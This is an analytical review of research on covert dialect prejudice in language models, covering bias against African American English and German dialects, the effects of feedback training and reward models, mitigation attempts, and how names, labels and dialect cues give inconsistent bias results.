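All the gaps except T5's are statistically significant, but the overall averages are a poor guide to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published test statistics imply that each made only about 600 judgements per dialect in each experiment, compared with about 36,000 for the four versions of GPT-2. GPT-2 and RoBERTa made about 98% of the conviction judgements, so their results almost entirely determine the average gap of 6.6 points, which is less than half the gap in either newer model. The estimates for the newer models are also less precise. Even if all 600 judgements were independent, GPT-4's conviction gap would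 have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

The rates also don't measure how often a model would convict defendants or sentence them to death if asked directly. Models may favour one of the two words whatever the text, so Hofmann and colleagues divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a statement from the defendant, and counted the word with the higher result. Suppose that a model gives "life" 90% and "death" 10% without a statement, and 88% and 12% after a tweet. The results are 0.98 for "life" (88/90) and 1.2 for "death" (12/10), so this counts as a death sentence, although the model still gives "life" about seven times the probability of "death". The method is reasonable for detecting which way a dialect pushes a model, but it can't show how many of the model's actual verdicts would change.

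### Same meaning or different meaning

If the AAE and SAE tweets were about different subjects, a model might be responding to the subjects rather than to the dialect. Translating each tweet is meant to rule this out. Hofmann and colleagues also ran every experiment on a second collection of 2,000 tweets that were not translations of one another. These are less controlled but more realistic, because real applicants don't post translations of each other's tweets.

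The averages are in the same direction in both settings, but the gaps differ a good deal in size. Each figure below is the rate for AAE minus the rate for SAE, in percentage points. The last row comes from another experiment, in which the models judged whether the writer had a high or low IQ.

| Judgement | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Sentenced to death | 3.0 | 8.5 |
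| Judged to have a low IQ | 4.7 | 10.8 |

The conviction gap is larger when the meanings match, so differences in subject don't simply add to the effect of dialect. GPT-3.5's adjective scores also differ between the two collections, with a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.70 or more for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. GPT-3.5 linked AAE with words such as "musical" and "artistic" only when the meanings matched.

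The translations are not perfect either. One turns "finna", which means "about to", into "finally". In another pair, the AAE tweet refers to a man with a form of the N-word, and the translation uses "guy". A model that treats these two versions differently could be reacting to a word that comes close to naming a race.

Hofmann and colleagues avoided these problems by changing one grammatical feature at a time in short phrases. They measured "stereotype strength", the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 study minus the average score of the other adjectives. A strength of 0.10 means that switching to AAE raises the probability of the stereotypical words by about 10% relative to the rest.

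| Feature | AAE | SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be" for habits | she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| "finna" | she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| "been" without "has" | she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| no "is" or "are" | she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| "ain't" | she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
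| "stay" for frequent habits | she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| no "-s" on the verb | she sing | she sings | 0.013 |

All eight averages are significantly above zero, although some features had no clear effect in individual models. These phrases contain no slurs or revealing subject matter, so they are the best evidence that grammar alone can trigger the stereotypes. The researchers ran the test only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

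A related test, which did include GPT-3.5, used software to insert AAE features into ordinary sentences of 10 to 15 words. Sentences with at least three features produced an average stereotype strength of 0.069, compared with 0.029 for sentences with one feature. In GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.174 and 0.072. *Sounding Black*, an experiment with recordings of Black American and British men, examined the same relationship in people, who attach more stereotypes to speakers they think sound more typically Black.

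### Dislike of any dialect, or of any error

A model might respond in the same way to any dialect, or to any text that departs from standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested both explanations on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

They tested for a general bias against dialects using 226 short stories in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English, each paired with its SAE original. To test for a bias against errors, they introduced random errors into the SAE tweets, with each word having a 25% chance of a change, such as a missing letter or an extra word. The table shows the stereotype strength of each kind of text compared with its SAE version.

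| Model | AAE stories | Appalachian stories | Indian English stories | AAE tweets | Damaged tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| RoBERTa | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| T5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −0.015 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| All three | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.097 | 0.048 |

AAE produced the strongest stereotypes in every model, and its average was significantly higher than Appalachian English's. Hofmann and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the models are biased against dialects in general. The results show that a general bias can't be the full explanation, but it may still be part of one. Appalachian English produced about half the effect of AAE, and in RoBERTa, Indian English produced nearly as much. The researchers reply that AAE and Appalachian English share features such as "ain't", and that Americans hold some of the same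 stereotypes about both groups. They also compared "finna" with "fixin to", a Southern phrase with the same meaning, and found stereotype strengths of 0.070 for "finna" and 0.033 for "fixin to".

This test uses only adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933, so a model could associate people from Appalachia with different but equally hostile stereotypes and still get a low score. The experiment therefore shows that the models link these 1933 stereotypes more strongly to AAE than to the other two dialects, but not whether the models treat speakers of those two dialects fairly.

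The damaged tweets also produced about half the effect of AAE. Hofmann and colleagues point out that random damage sometimes imitates AAE, for instance by deleting "is" or the final "g" of "going". They add that the damaged text was much harder for the models to predict than AAE, so it should have had the larger effect if the models were reacting to deviation in general. Their most convincing reply is a test of an error that does not exist in AAE, "he am going" for "he is going". It produced a strength of −0.005, effectively zero, whereas a general reaction to bad grammar would have produced a measurable effect. Still, the damaged text had about two thirds of the effect of AAE in GPT-2, and accidental resemblance may not account for all of it.

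Neither explanation has been ruled out for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by these experiments, and those two models had the largest gaps in convictions.

### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether covert prejudice decreases as models get larger. Larger models predicted AAE text more accurately but did not show less covert prejudice. Stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. It barely changed in GPT-2, from 0.087 in the smallest version to 0.089 in one about thirteen times as large. GPT-3.5, the largest model compared, had the highest strength, 0.187, but it was also trained differently. The evidence that covert prejudice increases with model size is therefore mixed.

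To study the effect of human feedback, the dialect experiments compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They measured how strong the stereotypes were and how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Overt favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
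| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |

(The Nature version prints GPT-3's overt favourability as 0.221, without the minus sign. The preprint's −0.221 fits the published test statistic and the mostly negative adjectives.)

Answers about Black people improved greatly, while the associations with AAE hardly moved. But going by the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in covert strength runs from about −0.03 to 0.10, which is consistent with a fall of up to a fifth or a rise of more than half. Hofmann and colleagues write in their discussion that models with feedback training show stronger covert prejudice, but their test does not establish this. The University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human monitoring has had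 "no impact" on dialect bias, which the test does not establish either. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, and the feedback training was not the only thing OpenAI changed between them.

### Biased choices in models that pass explicit tests

Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 passed their first tests. When a question about people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time, and it showed little difference between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions. They then gave eight models two less direct tests covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, are also old now.

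In the word association test, the model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group words next to each. GPT-4, for example, had to label fourteen school subjects "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The bias score adds the share of "girl" labels that went to humanities and the share of "boy" labels that went to sciences, and subtracts 1:

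5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype completely. GPT-4 scored 1 in an example where it assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. On average, the models showed stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

In the second test, a model chooses between people. For example, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. When assigning a secretarial job and an executive one, it more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. The models' choices again disadvantaged the marginalised group on average, though less consistently than their word associations. The models refused to answer about 20% of these questions,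 but none of the word association prompts.

GPT-4 showed less bias when it answered yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It agreed in 91% of cases that female students should study science, and in every case that they should study humanities. Bai and colleagues designed the side-by-side choices because psychologists have found that such comparisons are better at revealing implicit bias in people. The design also requires a model to assign each workshop to a different person, so it can't recommend both for management, and even a slight leaning can decide every case.

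Bai and colleagues report that the associations predict the choices. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high with a complete association as with none. However, they measured this by putting both tasks in one prompt, so the prompt and output already included GPT-4's word list when it chose. Some of the link may come from the model staying consistent with what it had just written.

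Only some of these tests measure covert bias in the sense that the dialect experiments do. The names Julia and Ben are indirect cues, but "girl", "boy" and "Black candidate" state the group explicitly, and only the question is indirect. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) group word associations, generated texts and decisions together as ways to detect implicit bias. The distinction still matters to a developer, because removing group labels from an application would remove the cue in some of Bai and colleagues' tests but leave a dialect unchanged.

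### Does feedback training hide prejudice?

Hofmann and colleagues argue that feedback training hides racial prejudice without removing it. In their account, a model first learns the prejudice from pretraining on web text, which contains both open racism and mockery of AAE. This is likely, and they cite other research in which models picked up prejudices from their training text, but they did not trace the adjectives in their own results to particular sources.

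Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers correct only the prejudice they recognise. Most people recognise open racism, but far fewer notice prejudice against a dialect. They say common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. If they are right, feedback should improve what a model says about Black people without changing how it responds to AAE.

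The comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fits this prediction, and later work on other forms of bias partly supports it. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked bias in two small Llama 3.2 models through post-training. Explicit bias fell steadily, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked each version either to rate its agreement with a statement linking "black" with guilt, weapons or other negative ideas, or to pair the words itself. Post-training cut agreement with the statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it raised the share of stereotypical pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no preference.

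When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time. It did so 93.6% of the time when they stated that the words were colours, almost the same as with the bare words. They conclude that the post-trained model treats "black" as a colour unless the context makes race obvious, so any training it has had about race does not take effect. Measurements inside the smaller Llama 3 8B supported this, and fine-tuning that model to treat the words as racial terms reduced the stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%.

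This supports the claim that a model's safeguards depend on recognising race. It also suggests another possible explanation for the most striking word-association results, including GPT-4's perfect score with "black" and "white". A model that pairs the colour black with "agony" may be repeating old symbolism about dark and light. Sun and colleagues count any association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. That rule is defensible for judging harm, but it is a weak basis for concluding that the model holds a belief about Black people. Bai and colleagues, too, found smaller biases with African names than with the word "black".

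The final step, from "feedback leaves the covert associations in place" to "feedback hides prejudice", is the weakest. Feedback can hide prejudice only if the overt and covert answers come from the same prejudice, yet Hofmann and colleagues themselves describe overt and covert bias as fundamentally different. A model might learn one set of associations from what people write about Black people and another from how people react to AAE. Feedback could then remove much of the first set without changing the second, which would not amount to hiding prejudice.

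The right fix depends on which account is correct. If a single prejudice produces both kinds of answer, weakening it would improve both. If the associations are separate, training on examples about named groups will do little for people who write in AAE, and developers will need to train on pairs of texts in the two dialects.

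## Whether dialect prejudice persists in later models

Studies since the original dialect experiments have found that newer models, some released as recently as October 2025, still judge people who write in AAE more harshly than people who write the same thing in SAE. They have also found a similar prejudice against speakers of German dialects. These later studies disagree with the original study, and partly with one another, about what happens when a prompt names the group.

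### Newer models

In early 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dialect test used 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each in an SAE version and an AAE version with features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table gives the average share of yes answers for AAE minus the share for SAE, in percentage points.

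| Question | Gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

An employer who tested the same models only with names would conclude that they slightly favour Black applicants.

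The questions about tone and education are partly about the text itself. A reader might also call a casual message in SAE unprofessional, but Törnberg did not test informal SAE separately. Some of the hireability gap may therefore be a penalty for informal writing. The models answered each question 50 times, but the hireability result is based on only 15 pairs of texts.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original study on a small scale, with three newer models and 15 pairs of sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor for each writer, it chose janitor for 14 of the AAE versions and 8 of the SAE versions. It also described 10 of the AAE writers and 3 of the SAE writers as lazy. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no gap in the choice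 of job, but both were less willing to trust the AAE writers with an important task. Dialect made little difference to whether any of the three models judged a writer likely to get into trouble.

The sentences are not closely matched. For example, "I am exhausted after working all day" becomes "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word, and one of the SAE sentences contains "ain't". Ullasci and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it suggests that the pattern persists in at least one recent commercial model.

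Most of the evidence concerns how models judge a writer's character from tweets or invented sentences. Researchers have rarely given a model a full job application, loan request or court file in both dialects. The most capable models in the follow-up studies, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so these studies don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 treat AAE.

### Rating two texts side by side

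Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets from Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, which form six opposite pairs such as polite and rude. Each prompt contained either a single tweet or the AAE and SAE versions together. The researchers ran each prompt five times and kept the most common score.

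When the models rated tweets alone, all three generally gave AAE lower scores on the good traits and higher scores on the bad ones. This replicates the 2024 finding and extends it from word probabilities to explicit ratings. The gap was largest for language-related traits. For "articulate", Cohen's d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in every model, while for "determined" it was below 0.2.

Most gaps grew when the models rated the two versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52% on average. The table shows the average side-by-side rating for AAE minus the average for SAE, in points on the five-point scale.

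| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulate | −0.81 | −0.64 | −1.48 |
| Intelligent | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.59 |
| Determined | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.03 |
| Lazy | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Stupid | +0.69 | +0.39 | +0.85 |
| Aggressive | +0.34 | +1.08 | +0.51 |
| Incoherent | +1.21 | −0.58 | +1.40 |

(The figure for GPT-4o-mini on "incoherent" contradicts the study's own description of that model, so it may be a misprint.)

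One plausible reason for the increase is that when two tweets have the same meaning, the model can compare only their dialect. But the prompt for a single tweet mentions only "this content", while the side-by-side prompt asks for scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", so some of the increase may come from asking about people instead of texts.

The result for Llama is also less certain than the result for DeepSeek-V3. Llama refused to rate about 40% of the tweets shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, and the researchers left refusals out, so the two conditions cover different tweets. When they repeated the test on two other versions of Llama, the gaps for unlabelled tweets shown side by side were smaller than in Llama 3.1.

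Employers compare applicants with one another, so the side-by-side format is closer to some real uses. However, real applicants also differ in experience and skills, which a model can also use to rank them. The experiment shows that comparison can enlarge the effect of dialect, but it doesn't measure how often dialect would change the order of a real shortlist.

### German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, extended the question to German, whose regional dialects don't mark a racial minority. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

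Bui and colleagues adapted the two tests that Bai and colleagues had used for race and gender, and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. The models assigned adjectives to a writer of dialect and a writer of standard German, and made choices such as which of them should apply to be a farmworker and which a psychiatrist. The score for these choices runs from −1 to 1, and a score of s means the model followed the stereotype in (1 + s)/2 of cases. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education when it saw only the texts, so it gave the dialect writer the job that needs less schooling about 95% of the time.

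As in Bai and colleagues' test, the forced choice exaggerates the strength of the prejudice, but the leaning was very consistent, with a significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations of model, trait and type of cue. Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones from the same family, including in all 22 comparisons of text-based choices that showed a significant difference. Hofmann and colleagues also reported more covert prejudice in larger models.

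Errors alone do not explain the bias. When the researchers introduced errors into about half the words in the standard German texts, the models' adjectives showed less bias than they did for real dialect on every trait except friendliness.

The German study suggests that a general prejudice against dialects could explain a substantial part of the prejudice against AAE, though it can't explain all of it. The models treated writers of all seven dialects in that study as careless and uneducated, and none of those dialects has any connection to African Americans. A speaker of AAE may face both this prejudice and a racial one.

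### Naming the race and naming the dialect

Two of the later studies seem to reverse the 2024 finding that models respond better to the name of a group than to its dialect. When Kondapally and colleagues told the models which tweet was in AAE and which in SAE, the side-by-side gaps grew in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. In the German study, some prompts replaced the text with a description such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect". Across the choices, results for the description and the text differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the description produced more bias in 88% of them.

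The conditions in the two studies aren't comparable, although Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contrary to the earlier one. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and showed no AAE, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect, never mentioned race, and kept the tweet in the prompt. The later study therefore measured the effect of labeling a dialect that was already in the prompt. A model could easily describe Black people favorably and AAE unfavorably. The label "SAE" may also encourage a model to rate the other tweet lower for departing from the standard. The effect of naming the dialect also depended on the format. When the models rated tweets one at a time, it made the gaps smaller in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

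All these results fit the view that developers have trained models to be careful about race but have given little thought to dialect. To test this properly, researchers would need to show a model the same tweets labeled with the writer's race, the name of the dialect, both, and neither.

A more direct contradiction comes from *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues, 2025), which named racial groups much as Hofmann and colleagues had. In every model it compared, the five traits most closely linked with African Americans were unfavourable on average, whereas the same measure had been strongly favourable for GPT-3.5. Barnhart and colleagues warn that their estimates are noisy, because there are only a few words for a racial group, compared with thousands of tweets for testing dialect. Their models were small and open, mostly from the Llama family, so flattering answers about named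 racial groups may be a feature of the OpenAI models in the original study and not of language models in general.

Naming a race can also affect how a model serves its user. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two models complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a profile in which the user claimed to be, for example, a Black man and a sales executive. Others had no profile but gave the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or plain English. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B often evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt:

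| Request | Evasions by Gemma | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile, plain English | 630 | 28% |
| No profile, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No profile, plain English | 95 | 4% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. Their counts don't support this for AAE, because Gemma evaded slightly more requests in AAE than in plain English. The large difference is between requests with and without a profile. White and Singaporean profiles together led to 848 evasions, so stating any identity seems to have confused the model or made it cautious. The Black profile still fared worst, with a refusal rate 7.5 percentage points above the White profile's. The study doesn't contradict the dialect experiments, because Haq and Saldías never asked the models to judge the user, and their AAE condition consists of one invented instruction that begins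 "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

### Looking for the source in training

Barnhart and colleagues trained models themselves to isolate the effect of human feedback better than a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 could. They used three common methods to train the pretrained Llama 3 8B on people's choices of which answers were more helpful or less harmful, and repeated one of the methods on Mistral 7B. They applied matched guise probing before and after this training.

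Feedback training barely changed which traits the models covertly associated most strongly with AAE. One method, direct preference optimisation, raised the average trait's association with AAE by 0.175 in Llama 3, but favourable and unfavourable traits rose almost equally, and the standard deviation of the change across traits was only 0.031. Using a better design, this replicates the earlier result that ordinary feedback training leaves covert associations in place.

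The associations were less hostile than in the original study. When the AAE and SAE texts had the same meaning, Llama 3 linked AAE with both the most favourable and the least favourable traits, and SAE with neutral ones. Almost every model still linked AAE with less prestigious jobs when the texts differed in meaning.

The researchers also trained the models only lightly, adjusting a small set of added weights, usually in one pass through the data. Meta's own post-training of Llama 3 was far more extensive, and the link between dialect and how favourable a trait is was weakest in the resulting model. Barnhart and colleagues count this model as having a new bias, because nearly all traits became more probable after SAE than after AAE. But a shift that affects "brilliant" and "lazy" alike is weak evidence of prejudice. Their results do not rule out that longer training reduces prejudice.

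Feedback training could also add its own bias through the reward model, the second model that predicts people's preferences. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They also tested the models on the same prompts and answers converted into AAE with a set of rules. The reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" in SAE, but lower in AAE.

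All 17 reward models also gave answers converted from SAE to AAE lower scores than the originals, and preferred an SAE reply even when the prompt was in AAE. The result did not hold on 2,365 pairs in which people had written or spoken the AAE and the SAE was a translation of it. On those pairs, six reward models significantly favoured SAE and nine favoured AAE. Reward models may partly be responding to awkward conversions, since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one part of the conversion method at only 3 out of 5.

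For one of their training methods, Barnhart and colleagues used a reward model that Mire and colleagues had found to favour SAE in both sets of texts. Training Llama 3 with this reward model hardly changed the traits that Llama 3 associated with AAE. So a reward model's preference for SAE may not lead a language model to associate AAE speakers with more negative traits, at least in a short training run.

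Dialect prejudice may do more to shape how models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets and found that they were more likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to produce "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". Rewriting people's words in this way harms them differently from judging them less employable, and a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other.

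### Attempts to reduce the gap

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Ullasci and colleagues tried telling the model to be an unbiased analyst, and telling it to check step by step whether it was judging the content or the dialect. They also tried a procedure with three requests: one to answer, one to find stereotypes and unsupported assumptions in the answer, and one to rewrite it. Another language model scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score for AAE minus the average for SAE.

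| Model | No instruction | Unbiased analyst | Step by step | Critique and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Both instructions helped Claude and made Llama worse. When Llama reasoned step by step, it trusted 14 of the 15 SAE writers with an important task and only 2 of the AAE writers, compared with 11 and 7 without the instruction. The critique reduced the gap in all three models. But the scores depend on a judge that may have the same prejudice it is used to measure, and a lower score doesn't always mean a fairer decision. Under the step-by-step instruction, Claude began declining to assign adjectives or names at all, which is sensible when the question is about a stranger's character but doesn't help an employer who needs the model to assess someone.

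Kondapally and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a similar instruction not to let dialect influence its evaluation. The gaps shrank for some traits, but the effect was small and unreliable.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task. They trained Llama to give the AAE version of each tweet the same score it had given the SAE version. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the gaps in "lazy", "unsophisticated" and "incoherent" shrank, while those in "aggressive" and "rude" grew. For several good traits, such as "intelligent" and "articulate", the results improved according to the study's introduction but worsened according to its results section. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

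The model was fine-tuned only on single tweets, so it may have learned to give certain scores without learning to ignore dialect. Fine-tuning also cut refusals from about 40% of single tweets to 5.5% for AAE and 2.9% for SAE, so the ratings before and after cover different tweets and are harder to compare. A fairer test would include side-by-side examples in the training and compare only tweets that the model rated both before and after fine-tuning.

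*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports better results from changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal states after AAE and after SAE, then added a multiple of that average at the four layers that most affected its choice of dialect. This made all six models more likely to continue AAE text in AAE, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative, and did little damage to their SAE. But the method works by making a model treat its input as more like AAE. If the model associates AAE with laziness, the change could strengthen that association. The study measured only how the models continued a text, so someone would need to repeat the trait and job tests on the altered models before using them to make decisions about people.

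## Whether models respond to the group or to the signal

Models often respond differently to names, dialects and explicit labels that signal the same group. The 19 models that Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, but rated writers of AAE as far less hireable than writers of SAE. Researchers who use any of these cues often describe their results as a bias for or against a group such as Black people, which assumes that the cues are interchangeable.

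### What a cue carries besides the group

Names suggest social status and birthplace as well as race. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), ten volunteers rated 30 names, many of which came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of employers. They recognised the intended race every time, but they also judged Black names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and White names in none. They took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and found Black names less familiar than the others. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

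If a model treats the names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington differently, it could be responding to race, class, familiarity or some mixture of these. The mixture may also differ between models. When Morla and colleagues asked four models about the same names, one labeled 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while a Qwen model labeled none of them that way. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that a model can link a surname to an elite university without using that link in a decision.

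How hard a name is to pronounce could also affect a model's decisions. In the four hiring results where names made a detectable difference, White men's names scored lowest, and the volunteers had also found those names harder to pronounce than most. Morla and colleagues removed the names with the surname Schroeder, which included the hardest one. White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four results, and the pattern grew stronger in two, which is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause.

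More realistic cues make it harder to tell what a model responded to, because they carry information besides the person's group. A reader may also take a dialect as a sign of informality, region or education. An earlier conversation with the user adds a topic and a lot of extra text. An explicit label such as "Black male" adds the least, but few people introduce themselves that way when they ask for advice.

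### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared the cues directly. They started with 501 questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether some treatment was illegal, then varied details such as symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions. The correct answers don't depend on the user's race or gender, so the researchers count any gap between groups as bias.

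They signalled the user's group in four ways. Some prompts began with a line of stored memory that gave a first name, and others with a line that stated the user's race or gender. In a third set, a real person's earlier conversation with a chatbot came before the question. For the fourth, GPT-5 nano translated the question into AAE, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. Of the 14.8 million prompts, about 8.7 million use names and 5.8 million use conversations, but only 14,440 are in AAE, one for each question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

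The researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue. If a model recommends a salary of $100,000 without a cue and $101,000 when the user is called Tyrone, the change is $1,000. Repeating this for every question gives a list of changes for each cue. The correlation between two cues' lists shows whether the cues move the same answers in the same direction.

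| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, AAE and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

A model's answers changed in more similar ways when the same cue signaled Black and White users than when different cues signaled users of one group. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity matters more than which group it signals.

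The comparison between 0.66 and 0.98 is somewhat uneven because replacing a Black name with a White one changes one word, while replacing a name with a conversation changes most of the prompt. Random error also affects the two figures differently. The researchers calculated every list of changes by subtracting the same no-cue answers, which they sampled at most three times per question. Any random error in those answers enters all the lists and makes them look more alike. The name results are averages over many names, but each question has only one AAE translation, so the AAE list is noisier and its correlation of 0.49 is probably too low.

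A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't mean that the model treats the two groups equally. If it recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the two lists would be 1, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice.

In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender in eight of nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others. A test with a single cue would have given the opposite direction to the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Results for AAE differed from the majority in six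 of the nine combinations, while results for names rarely did. However, the study has three lists of names and only one dialect, so the majority may lean towards names.

These figures count reversals of any size. With so many prompts, the intervals for names and conversations can be narrow enough to distinguish gaps that few users would notice, and names usually produced little or no average gap. Some of the disagreement may also come from a difference in design, because the AAE results compare Black-associated text with unmarked SAE, while the name results compare Black names with White names.

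*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six persona cues in seven models on writing and advice tasks. The cues were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could still change a study's conclusions about bias. The study didn't include dialect, the cue that diverged most in the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues.

### Guessing the group and reacting to the text

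Tonneau and colleagues identify two reasons why the cues give different results. One is that some cues reveal much more to a model about the user's race than others. To measure this, they asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
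|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% | about 0% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | below 2% | below 2% | about 0% |

The other reason is that cues change the text in ways unrelated to race. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. AAE lowered the grade level of the prompts, and earlier conversations raised it.

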